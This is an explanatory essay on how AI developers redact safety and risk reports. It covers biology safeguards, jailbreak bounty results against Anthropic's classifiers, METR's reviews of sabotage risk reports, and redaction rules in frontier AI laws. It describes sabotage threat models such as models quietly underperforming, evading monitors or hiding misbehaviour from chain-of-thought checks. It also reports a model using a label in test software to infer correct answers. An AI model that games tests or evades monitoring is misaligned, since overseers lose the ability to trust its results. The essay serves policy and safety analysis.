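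The kinds of tests have changed little since Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, which also covered virology tasks, expert ratings and trials of whether the model helps people plan to acquire a weapon. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 gave dangerous help, so it applied stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), a redacted version of a longer internal document, describes these safeguards. The table compares what the two companies published with what they withheld.

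| Developer | Published | Withheld | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2026 | Score and origin of the tacit-knowledge test | The questions | Keeping them out of training data |
| OpenAI, 2026 | That it studied three attack scenarios, each with a different pathogen and attacker | The scenarios | They could be dangerous to publish |
| OpenAI, 2026 | General design and error rates of its filters | A fuller internal report | Some details could help attackers |
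| OpenAI, 2026 | That Astra broke into a browser and an operating system in tests | Product names and methods | Systems may still be unpatched |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Its argument that the safeguards are adequate | Parts of the internal version | Company secrets, help to attackers, unfinished analysis |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Expert ratings and the rating scale | The scenarios rated | None alongside the ratings |

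Some of these reasons will stop applying sooner than others. Keeping questions out of training data matters only while a company still uses the test, and OpenAI is considering retiring the tacit-knowledge test because models of Astra's generation may be too capable for it to be useful. If OpenAI keeps the questions secret after that, preventing misuse would be a plausible reason, because they cover every stage of creating a biological weapon.

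Anthropic's 2025 report gives three reasons for its omissions in a single sentence but doesn't match them to particular passages, so a reader can't tell whether a given gap protects the public, protects Anthropic's business or covers unfinished work. OpenAI's GPT-4 report combines competition and safety in the same way.

### A safeguard with a published design

Anthropic has been much more open about one kind of filter. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build a system that blocks detailed help with weapons even when a jailbreak gets past the model's training to refuse. The paper focuses mainly on universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a field, because someone without expertise would need reliable help with many steps to make a weapon.

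The method starts from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what to block and what to allow. A language model writes example questions and answers of both kinds, and software translates and rephrases them to add variety. Anthropic uses the examples to train two classifiers, models that sort text into categories. One checks the user's prompt, and the other checks the answer as the chatbot writes it and can stop it partway.

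After each token t, the second classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If z_t is its raw score and σ converts a score into a probability, the estimate during training is

p_t = (1 − ω) σ(z_t) + ω max σ(z_s), for all s up to t

The weight ω starts at 0 and rises to 1 by three quarters of the way through training. At first the classifier learns from each token separately, which keeps training stable. Later, training uses its highest estimate so far, because a filter's decision to stop an answer can't be undone.

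Sharma and colleagues also published their rules for chemical weapons and a list of tips for others building similar systems. They say in a footnote that they omitted certain details "to preserve system security".

Anthropic first tested a prototype safeguard by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 people actively took part and, by Anthropic's estimate, spent more than 3,000 hours trying. Nobody got it to answer all ten target questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic, so Anthropic could not have sold it. An improved version cut the success rate of a set of automated jailbreak attempts from 86 percent to under 5 percent. It needed 23.7 percent more computing and refused an extra 0.38 percent of conversations, though wrongful refusals rose more noticeably for chemistry questions.

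To illustrate what the filter is worth, Sharma and colleagues imagined a weapons project as a chain of steps that must all succeed. With an unguarded model, each step works 95 percent of the time. With the filter, they assumed from their best tester's results that an attacker gets full detail 60 percent of the time and otherwise gets partial detail, which works half the time:

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

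Over ten steps, the attacker's chance of success falls from about 60 percent to 7 percent. These figures overstate the benefit if attackers can notice a failed step and retry it, as they often could.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a later Anthropic paper, reports weaknesses in the earlier design. The improved version replaces the separate classifiers with one that reads the prompt and answer together. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries to the old system and 2 in 226,000 to the new one. The new system's rate is about half the old one's, but two cases are too few for a precise comparison.

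The new classifier needed about 50 percent more computing power than the old pair, so Cunningham and colleagues added a lighter first check that monitors the chatbot's internal activity while it writes and passes on only suspicious conversations. The final system needed a fortieth as much computing power as the new classifier alone, or under 4 percent as much as the old pair. It flagged 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic, and in 1,700 hours of testing nobody found a universal jailbreak that gave answers as detailed as an unguarded model's. Experts working outside the bounty programme had found some in an intermediate version, with substantial effort.

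OpenAI's current filters have much the same structure. A fast classifier, based partly on the model's internal activity, picks out conversations about biology or cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model decides whether to block the response. Sharma and colleagues cite earlier classifier filters from 2023, so the similarity doesn't show that OpenAI copied Anthropic. Because both companies now publish their general design, a third would have trouble arguing that publishing its own would endanger the public.

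Anthropic also published commercially valuable information. Customers notice a filter mainly when it refuses a harmless request or makes the service more expensive, and the 2026 paper explains how to reduce both problems. A company worried only about copying would have withheld those methods.

### When openness helps attackers more than defenders

Security researchers have long disagreed about how much to publish about flaws. Those who favour openness argue that attackers will find the flaws anyway, and that outsiders find some the owner missed and press for repairs. Advocates of secrecy reply that even delaying attackers is valuable, especially when there is no good fix.

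Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that the answer depends on the field. They consider whether attackers and defenders would get the knowledge anyway, whether they could use it, and whether a defence exists that can spread cheaply. A simplified version of their argument multiplies two probabilities:

risk = chance that attackers have the knowledge × chance that the weakness is still open

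A rule of publishing details that works for software can fail badly in biology, and some invented figures show why. Suppose attackers have a 50 percent chance of finding a software flaw themselves, and the flaw has a 90 percent chance of staying open if nobody publishes it. The risk that they can exploit it is 45 percent. If publication tells every attacker but leads to repairs that cut the chance of the flaw staying open to 10 percent, the risk falls to 10 percent. But if attackers have only a 10 percent chance of discovering a way to make a dangerous virus, and nobody can defend against it, publication raises the risk from 10 percent to 100 percent.

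Shevlane and Dafoe argued that disclosing software flaws mostly helps defenders, at least once the software's maker has had time to prepare a fix. Programmers can often write one within weeks and distribute it automatically. Knowledge of how to make pathogens is more useful to attackers, since some viruses, such as HIV, still have no vaccine. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They were thinking mostly of fake text and voices, which exploit social habits that a software update can't fix.

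Publication most helps people who can use a result but couldn't have discovered it. Capable AI models enlarge that group, even in cybersecurity. In one of OpenAI's tests, a model is given a description of a known browser flaw and its fix, and has to build a working attack. Astra got full marks. OpenAI suspects the score is inflated because Astra had seen some of the older flaws in training, but Astra also did much better than its predecessor on flaws disclosed after its training data ended. People who are slow to install an update are therefore in more danger once a flaw is public than they were in 2020. Disclosing a flaw after it has been fixed still helps defenders more than attackers, but less clearly than before.

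Biology filters are software that restricts access to biological knowledge, so they don't fit clearly into either category. A company can repair a filter on its own servers immediately, which is a reason to tell it about flaws. But only the company can make the repair, so reporting a flaw privately achieves most of what publishing it would. Anthropic got many of the benefits of openness by paying testers.

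Testing can partly show how much detail is safe to publish. Anthropic told its testers how the prototype's filters were arranged, and they still failed to find a universal jailbreak, which suggests that the general design is fairly safe to publish. OpenAI gave its testers the internal safeguard policies and the model's hidden reasoning, and says this made weaknesses easier to find. That supports withholding exact rules and gives a security reason for hiding reasoning traces, in addition to the reasons OpenAI gave in 2024.

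OpenAI has not published how much access to the policies helped testers find weaknesses. It could measure this by comparing how long testers with the policies and testers with only ordinary access take to find a serious weakness. Publishing the two times would quantify how much disclosure could help attackers without revealing the policies.

### Why the misuse reason is hard to test

When a company withholds the rules of its biology filter, attackers don't learn where the gaps are, rivals have to write their own rules, and critics can't show that the rules are badly drawn. As with DeepMind's unpublished papers, outsiders can't infer the motive from the omission alone.

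Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, wrote that Anthropic's filter switched users to a weaker model for a sometimes "comically" broad range of biology questions. A biologist could judge from the filter's rules whether this was careful or careless, but without them she has to try questions one at a time. Mowshowitz also noted that Anthropic had taken measures to stop rivals from using Fable 5 for some advanced AI research. One product can therefore contain both filters that protect the public and measures that protect the company's business, and a company could cite misuse to avoid describing either.

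Later events don't show whether withholding details made a difference. If no attack happens, secrecy may have worked or nobody may have tried, and if an attack does happen, the attacker may not have needed the missing details. Evidence of biological misuse, such as Anthropic's own cases, shows that the danger is real but not that publishing a particular passage would have increased it.

When a company claims that a passage is too dangerous to publish, the best evidence is the passage itself, which the company can't safely release if the claim is true. Someone outside the company has to read it in confidence to check the claim, as METR did with one redaction that a developer had made on public-safety grounds. Such checks matter more now that some laws on advanced AI allow redactions for public safety.

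### Signs of a genuine concern about misuse

Outsiders can still get some idea of why a company withholds material from who is allowed to see it. A company that fears only misuse should be willing to show the material to a government testing institute and to a rival's safety staff, provided both can keep it secret. A company that fears copying would hesitate to show the rival, and one that fears embarrassment would hesitate to show the government.

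By this test, the developers' behaviour so far is mostly consistent with concern about misuse, but the evidence is thin. OpenAI showed its biological attack scenarios to selected outsiders and let four private testing firms see which layer of its safeguards had blocked them. The UK's AI Security Institute tested prototypes of Anthropic's classifiers, although testing a filter doesn't require seeing its rules. The companies chose most of these recipients themselves, and none is known to be a competitor. Members of the Frontier Model Forum may share such material with each other, but outsiders can't see whether they do.

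Readers can also check whether a company that withholds its methods still publishes its results. Fear of misuse is a poor reason to hide a filter's rate of wrongful refusals, because an attacker gains little from knowing it. The same is true of most summary scores, though a very high score might help an attacker choose which model to try.

OpenAI did publish some unflattering results. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9 percent of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66.2 percent, but Astra still failed to refuse about one in six. The share of harmless requests that it allowed fell from 99 to 95.3 percent. OpenAI also admitted that early versions of Astra had used a label in a protein test's software to work out how many answers were correct. Anthropic disclosed the experts'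 successful jailbreaks of its intermediate filter. These admissions make it less likely that the companies withheld details purely to protect their reputations, although nobody outside can tell which results they left out.

Secrecy meant to prevent misuse should end when the danger does, so timing offers a further check on whether that was the reason for it. The clearest cases are in cybersecurity. OpenAI says it reported the browser and operating-system flaws to the software's maintainers and withheld the product names because some systems might still be unpatched. That reason will no longer apply once most users have installed the patches, and anyone can then check whether OpenAI publishes the names.

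Fear of misuse can justify keeping a gap in a biology filter secret until the gap is closed. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026 its filters did not run on conversations with the contractors who rate its models. About 50,000 people had this access, and announcing the gap while it was open would have told them that they could ask about weapons without the filters. That reason for silence ended in April, and Anthropic disclosed the gap later in 2026 even though it was embarrassing. The delay would also have suited a company that wanted to postpone bad publicity, but a company that wanted above all to avoid it had no obvious reason to disclose the number of conversations.

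Knowledge of how to make a pathogen may always be dangerous, so a company can be justified in keeping it secret permanently. Outsiders therefore can't infer the company's motive from how long the secrecy lasts, and have to rely much more on whether it lets independent experts read the material.

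## Redacted risk reports and the reviewers who read the originals

Anthropic has let METR, an outside organisation that evaluates advanced AI models and runs on donations, read passages that Anthropic cut from reports on its models' risks and say publicly whether the cuts were justified. This is the closest thing in AI to a direct test of whether a company's reasons for withholding information are pretexts, because METR could compare the stated reasons with the redacted text.

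The reports deal mostly with sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. For example, a model might quietly do poor work on safety research or corrupt its successors' training data. To argue that this risk is low, Anthropic has to describe what its models can do, how it trained them and how it monitors them inside the company, all of which competitors would like to know.

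### How METR reviewed the first report

Anthropic wrote the first report in summer 2025 as a pilot. It argued that Claude Opus 4 and similar models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. On 20 August it gave a small METR team the draft, its proposed redactions and the text that would replace them. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) followed on 28 October. Anthropic had asked METR to assess the redactions on four criteria:

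- Scope: what kind of information Anthropic removed, and how much.
- Justification: whether METR agreed with the reasons that Anthropic gave publicly.
- Balance: whether the redactions struck a reasonable balance between Anthropic's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency.
- Materiality: whether any removed passage mattered to METR's disagreements with the report.

Reviewers could expose a pretext by checking a redaction's justification (whether the stated reason is true) and its materiality (whether the missing text would change a reader's view of the risk). If a company cut a bad test result and called it a trade secret, the redaction would fail both tests. A redaction can also fail only one, because a mislabelled passage may be trivial and a real trade secret may be what a reader needs to judge the company's argument.

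Anthropic's redactions were fairly small. They covered technical details of how it filters training data, how it trains its models and how the models differ across generations, along with the status of some internal research. According to Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), the redacted text would either directly increase the risk of misuse or reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify disclosure.

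METR agreed that everything Anthropic had removed fell into these two categories. It thought the missing details would plausibly have helped competitors, and that publishing them would have done little good for transparency or safety, or even some harm. It concluded the redactions were justified on balance. METR also confirmed that the public version marks every place where text is missing, which readers could not check themselves.

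### The two redactions that mattered

Two of the removed items were material to METR's assessment: an estimate of the increase in effective compute from Opus 4's predecessor to Opus 4, and details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4.

Effective compute is the amount of computation that a developer would have needed to reach the same performance with a fixed set of algorithms. It counts better methods as if they were extra computing power:

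effective scale-up = increase in computing power × gain in algorithmic efficiency

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its standing safety framework, gives an example in which computing power and efficiency both triple, for a ninefold scale-up.

The estimate mattered because Anthropic argued that Opus 4 was too unreliable at complex tasks to be a serious saboteur. Part of the argument was that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than Claude Sonnet 3.7, and a modest increase in effective compute would support that. But a rival could use the same number to infer how much Anthropic's algorithms had improved. For example, if it estimated from chip purchases that Anthropic had tripled its computing power, and read that effective compute had risen ninefold, it could work out that the algorithms had become three times as efficient.

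METR recommended that Anthropic summarise what it had removed here. The final version says that Anthropic gave METR an estimate of the scale-up and some details about Opus 4.1, so readers know what kind of evidence exists and that METR saw it. METR thought it was right to withhold the rest. Anthropic could perhaps also have published an upper limit, as it did in December 2026 for the computing power behind most of that year's models.

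METR could confirm that the passage contained commercially sensitive information. Anthropic explained how it had made the estimate in that passage, but METR could not directly verify the number.

The review's most useful discovery came from a list of assumptions that METR asked Anthropic to confirm, not from a redacted passage. One assumption was that training had not directly penalised the model for writing about deception or other misbehaviour in its chain of thought. Anthropic first answered that there had been a negligible amount of such pressure. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The correction mattered because Google's accidental penalty later showed that such pressure can teach a model to stop mentioning what it does.

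Nothing suggests that Anthropic hid this on purpose, and it seems not to have known. Someone who only compared the redacted draft with the full one would have missed the error, because neither contained the correct information.

METR also wanted to check the company's answers against what its staff believed, but it managed to interview only one employee. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

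### Five redactions in March 2026

The next review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), covered Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and counted five redactions, each with a footnote. In 2025 METR had commented only on Anthropic's two general reasons for redacting text, but this time it could comment on the labels of individual passages, and it found some small faults.

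Anthropic had labelled four of the passages as intellectual property. One of these contained no intellectual property, though METR accepted that it was commercially sensitive. The fifth passage was labelled "public safety", which METR would have widened to "public safety and operational security". Operational security protects a company against people who want to break into its systems or get around its controls. The public has an interest in that too, particularly if the intruders want to steal a dangerous model, but the original label left out the company's own interest.

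METR also thought that Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage with little harm to itself. METR does not say which passage, and it could hardly describe the contents without disclosing them.

A sceptic would first question the redaction of the passage that contained no intellectual property, because "commercially sensitive", like Dye's definition of proprietary information, is broad enough to cover a merely embarrassing result. But METR judged that publishing any of the five passages would have harmed Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk, which would not be true of a passage that hid a serious failure.

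METR found imprecise labels and one redaction that was too broad, but no pretext. But five passages are a small sample. Even if 45 percent of a company's redactions were pretextual, a random sample of five would include none of them about one time in twenty.

These passages were also not a random selection, because Anthropic redacted them knowing that someone would check its reasons. In the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic said it would show the missing text to some external reviewers and ask them whether the redactions were appropriate. The disclosure models predict fewer false claims when a firm expects a check. METR's findings are good evidence about redactions made under those conditions, but much weaker evidence about ordinary system cards, where a company can usually leave things out without anyone comparing the card with a fuller version.

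### Evidence that was never in the report

While reviewing the Opus 4.6 report, METR sent Anthropic more than two dozen questions. Some of the answers contained information that was not in the report. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have included it.

One answer concerned SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic told METR that its experiments had methodological problems and that Opus 4.6 probably performed worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model and slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained undetected errors. Anthropic also said that an automated scan of training tasks, meant to find any that might reward power-seeking, had failed to run on 4 percent of the tasks. Its staff had done a basic check of those tasks and found nothing more worrying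 than in the scanned ones.

Neither fact would help a competitor much, and both are mildly embarrassing. If Anthropic had included them in the draft and redacted them as intellectual property, METR would presumably have objected, but they were never in the draft, so METR had no redaction to object to. Anthropic does not appear to have been hiding them, since it told METR and let METR publish them. Still, the public learned about them only because METR asked the right questions.

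A redaction leaves a visible gap with a stated reason, which a reviewer can check against the redacted text. A company that wanted to conceal something would therefore do better to leave it out of the draft than to redact it. METR rates whether a report explains its evidence adequately, which catches some omissions, but that is different from judging why the company left something out.

The difference mattered more in METR's next review, which covered one section of the broader risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026. In that section, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating scientific research. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic did not ask for comments on any specific redactions in the section. But the argument relied heavily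 on evidence that the public could not see, including internal tests, monitoring for signs that research was speeding up, and a staff survey. METR again did not review whether Anthropic should have left this evidence out.

The survey asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that none of them believed it met the threshold. METR saw the questionnaire and found that the lowest available answer was "unlikely", which meant any chance below 50 percent. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40 percent, Anthropic could have reported the same result.

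Five employees had given higher answers at first, as Anthropic disclosed in the model's system card, and the company had contacted them to clarify what they meant. One never directly answered the question again. In the original version of its review, METR (2026) called it a significant problem that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a no. METR expected Anthropic to correct the text.

METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests, and because in the months Opus 4.6 had been in public use, nobody had credibly reported that it was automating a field of research. The section that METR judged most harshly had no redactions for it to review, which suggests that the number of redactions is a poor measure of how open a report is.

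Anthropic may have left out the wording of its survey question because it thought the wording too minor to include. Competition can't explain the omission, since a rival would gain almost nothing from the wording. Anthropic did redact other parts of the February report. The table of contents marks an entire appendix as redacted, including its title. METR's review covered only the section on automated research and did not discuss that appendix.

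### Anthropic's rules for redaction and outside review

Anthropic's reviews began as experiments, and its Responsible Scaling Policy now sets rules for them. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, lists four grounds for redacting a risk report: legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. The list is not exhaustive. Anthropic promises to disclose the existence of every redaction in the public version and aims to justify each one briefly, though it warns that the justifications will often be very general.

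The policy defines the intellectual property ground to include "other confidential business information". Under that definition, the passage METR singled out in March would be correctly labelled. But the definition also makes the label less informative, because readers can't tell whether it covers a valuable training method or some business fact that Anthropic would rather keep to itself.

The policy requires outside review only if two conditions both hold:

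- The report covers a "highly capable" model. This means that, in Anthropic's judgement, the model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI is probably doubling the pace of AI progress.
- The report is "significantly redacted". This means that it omits information so important that someone who read only the public version could not meaningfully assess whether they agreed with its conclusions.

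Not requiring a special reviewer is reasonable when the public version contains everything important. The exemption for models that are not highly capable in the policy's sense is harder to defend, because it lets Anthropic redact their reports as heavily as it likes without triggering a mandatory review. By Anthropic's assessments, none of the models in METR's reviews was highly capable in this sense, so the current policy would not have required any of those reviews.

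This matters most for biological weapons. A model could be dangerous in biology long before it could replace Anthropic's researchers, and a report on that danger is especially likely to contain redactions for public safety. Yet the first condition depends only on automated AI research. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique, criticizes Anthropic for giving third parties a near-final version of that model to assess for other risks but disclosing no third-party assessment of chemical and biological risks. METR says it lacks expertise in those fields, so it couldn't easily fill this gap.

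The second condition depends on the judgement of people connected with the company. A report counts as significantly redacted if the chief executive, the officer responsible for the policy, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a separate oversight body) considers it so. The definition covers only redactions, so Anthropic would not trigger a review by relying on evidence that it never put in the report.

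Anthropic has two safeguards against a convenient judgement. It promises to show the unredacted report to at least 200 employees, who could object if the public version was misleading. Far more people than METR's small team would then know what was missing, though to object they would have to challenge their own employer. Anthropic also changed the policy in April 2026 so that the Trust can request an outside review even when the two conditions don't hold, and can approve the reviewers.

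A reviewer under the policy would have better terms than METR had. In METR's two reviews in 2026, Anthropic could veto publication. It didn't use the veto, even against the finding that its evidence was inadequate, but during the March review METR rephrased one point to reveal less about how Opus 4.6's training differed from its predecessor's. Under the policy, reviewers may publish anything that isn't confidential, including concerns about Anthropic's conduct. They would see the whole report except what Anthropic is legally barred from sharing or must withhold to preserve its legal rights. They also must not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with anyone who works there.

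These are still Anthropic's own rules, and Anthropic decides whether it has followed them. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes the risk reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they rely largely on self-reporting. *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos* argues that the company missed one of the policy's deadlines, since customers seem to have received Claude Mythos Preview well before 7 April 2026. Anthropic revised its rules for such updates the following month. The company can also reword the capability threshold that makes a review compulsory. It did so in April, saying it was only clarifying the meaning.

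### A report with no outside review

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report was 186 pages long, and the Trust did not ask for an outside review of it. The first condition for a mandatory review apparently was not met either. The Next Web reports that Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

Anthropic asked its own model, Claude Mythos 5, to review part of the draft. It gave the model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the text misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. This question was in one way broader than the one METR had answered, because it covered omissions. After a 24-minute review, Claude called the section candid and largely faithful. But it objected that Anthropic had fully redacted one of the incidents most informative about the model's alignment, when it could have published a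 more abstract account.

A model that assesses its own developer is hardly independent, as Claude acknowledged in its review, and nobody outside the company can check whether the incident was as informative as Claude said. The criticism is still worth taking seriously because Anthropic published it and called it fair. METR made a similar complaint in March, that Anthropic could have released part of a passage. Both objected that the company removed too much, not that it gave a false reason.

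Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was impressed by how many unflattering facts the August report contained. Reading it made him somewhat more optimistic about Anthropic, provided the company had not silently omitted the worst facts. An outside reviewer could have checked for such omissions, and he thought the Trust should request a review next time.

METR has since published an independent assessment of how AI was accelerating research at Anthropic in October 2026, the subject on which it had found the February report's evidence inadequate.

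### The terms of the Frontier Risk Report

METR has also tried writing the report itself. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report.

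No company had the right to approve that public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments. In other respects, they had more control over what readers could see than Anthropic had in the earlier reviews.

| | METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic's reports | Frontier Risk Report |
|---|---|---|
| Who argues how large the risk is | Anthropic, with METR commenting | METR |
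| Whether readers can see where a company removed something | Yes, for every redaction in the sabotage report | Only where METR thought it highly relevant to its conclusions |
| Whether METR publicly judges the reasons for redactions | Yes, for the sabotage report | No general assessment of the reasons |
| How a company could keep findings from the public | Veto the review | Withdraw silently, or withhold its non-public facts |

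Companies could withdraw at any point before they approved the release of any non-public information, and METR would not reveal that they had taken part. A company could therefore leave because it disliked its private report. If six companies had started and two had left after unfavourable findings, the public report would have listed only the four that stayed. Nothing indicates that any company did leave, but under these terms outsiders cannot know.

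Silent exit therefore prevents unraveling. METR presumably accepted this to persuade companies to join an untested process. That may have been a good choice for a first attempt, because a report on four companies is more useful than a stricter process that none of them would join.

Unmarked redactions are a smaller problem. METR says that companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. It admits losing some interesting details that supported its main claims. Readers therefore see weaker evidence for those claims than METR did, and must trust its judgement about what was important.

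METR acknowledges that its dependence on good working relationships with the companies affected both the design of the process and smaller decisions. It set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies.

Careful authors leave out weak and marginal claims, but METR may have been stricter with unflattering claims than with flattering ones, and it doesn't say whether it was. Avoiding comparisons is easier to justify, because rivals could use a ranking of internal models to see who was ahead. But it also removes some of the pressure on the company with the worst safeguards. METR stands by its conclusions and says future assessments should have clearer standards for what companies must disclose.

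### Reviewers who need an invitation

Companies that volunteer for a review are probably not typical. A company that uses trade secrecy to hide bad results has little reason to let METR read the originals, while a company with genuine secrets gains credibility from a favourable verdict. METR's findings are therefore reassuring about the redactions Anthropic showed it, but they can't be used to estimate how often other developers' claims of trade secrecy are genuine.

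For OpenAI, there is a list of redactions but no comparable verdict. Sato, a METR staff member, said METR had removed three things from its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5: details of a checklist OpenAI had completed, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some background about an interim report. He said none of this affected METR's conclusions or tone. Sato's list doesn't include OpenAI's reasons for the redactions, so readers can't judge those reasons. Fear of distillation would be a weak reason to remove a few extracts.

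METR's independence is also incomplete. It takes donations and has a conflict-of-interest policy, but AI companies give it free access to their models. Under Anthropic's policy, reviewers should not depend entirely on AI companies for their revenue, reputation and success. METR meets this standard for revenue. Its reputation rests partly on seeing things that other researchers can't, and a company can end that access by not inviting it back. METR's criticism of the February report shows that it will publish unwelcome findings, but outsiders can't tell which milder criticisms, if any, it left out to avoid a quarrel.

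Companies have a weaker excuse for refusing this kind of review than for refusing to publish. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. A leak is still possible, but the expected loss should be far smaller than from publication. A developer that cites competition as a reason not to publish a passage should be able to explain why competition also prevents it from showing the passage to a few people under a confidentiality agreement.

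The same secrecy prevents other experts from checking METR's work, including its verdict on the five passages from March. A second reviewer would help, particularly when judging a redaction requires knowledge of biology or computer security. Companies could also let reviewers revisit old redactions once the information has lost its value to competitors. Anthropic's policy has no rule for restoring redacted passages, although the increase in effective compute between two models from 2025 is presumably much less sensitive by now.

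METR could stop companies from withdrawing unnoticed, without any new powers, by announcing which ones had agreed to take part before it looked at their models. Readers could then ask why a company had withdrawn. Some companies might refuse to join under those terms, and METR cannot compel them. A regulator with a legal right to see the unredacted text would not need their consent.

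## Redaction clauses in frontier AI laws

In May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), promising to be open about how they assess and limit severe risks. A company could withhold information from the public if publishing it would increase risk, or would "divulge sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". It should still share the details with trusted parties such as its home government, "as appropriate". By February 2025, the UK Government had added more organisations to the list of signatories.

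Under this wording, a company has to compare its own loss from disclosing a commercial secret with what the public would gain, so the secret is not automatically exempt. California, New York and the EU have since written their own rules without that comparison for commercial secrets.

### Weighing secrets against public benefit

In *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, Belfield (2025) applied the Seoul test to information a company could share before it trains a new model. Rivals could use training dates to predict a release, but testers, schools and job centres could use them to prepare. Disclosing the planned computing power would reveal costs and probable performance, but would help governments predict what the model could do. Companies often call their datasets commercially sensitive, while others allege that disclosure would reveal copyrighted material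 and help people sue.

Belfield concludes that, for most of these items, someone must weigh the downsides against the benefits. The commitments leave that judgment to the company, which bears the downsides and receives little of the benefit.

The length of a training run, its computing power, the amount of data and the model's expected ability should be roughly consistent, so an outsider who knows all four can check them against one another. Redacting the computing power makes the other three figures harder to check.

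Belfield suggests splitting some disclosures in two. A company could tell the public that its security meets its commitments, and tell only the government which of five standard security levels it has reached.

### The rules in California, New York and the EU

California's *Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) covers companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its duties apply to those with yearly revenue above $500 million. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in 2026, copies most of SB 53's wording. Illinois has also enacted a law of this kind, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

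The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary, but it gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. The code's safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What large developers must publish | A safety framework, and summaries of the risk assessments for each new model | The same | Summaries of the framework and of a report on each model, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
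| What they may remove | What is necessary to protect trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey other laws | The same | What would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information |
| Must they describe and justify removals? | Yes, as far as the reason for the redaction allows | The same | No |
| Who has a right to the original | No official; the developer keeps it for five years | No official; the developer keeps it for five years | The EU's AI Office |
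| Who can overrule the developer | A court, if the attorney general sues | The same | The code has no procedure, but the AI Office assesses compliance |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Under the AI Act, 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 |

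In California and New York, readers can learn that a passage is missing, but no official has a stated right to read it. In the EU, officials see the whole document, but the public summary need not show where the developer removed material. Readers can't draw conclusions from omissions they don't know about, so any pressure to disclose has to come from the AI Office.

The AI Office receives far more than either state does. A developer must give it all the evaluation results relevant to understanding a model's systemic risks, and at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant test. Random selection makes it harder to show only flattering examples. If a fault occurs in one run in ten, five samples have only about a 41 percent chance of revealing it, but the office can ask for more. The report must also outline the company's plans for developing the model over the next six months, and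 should include any discovery about scaling or architecture that could materially change the risks. Much of this would be valuable to a rival, but the developer may redact the office's copy only where national security law requires it. The AI Act obliges the office to keep the information confidential.

Large developers must also regularly send both states summaries of the risks from models used inside the company. Public records laws don't apply to these summaries, so developers don't need to redact them and the public never sees them, even though they cover the models outsiders know least about.

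### How New York gave up access to the originals

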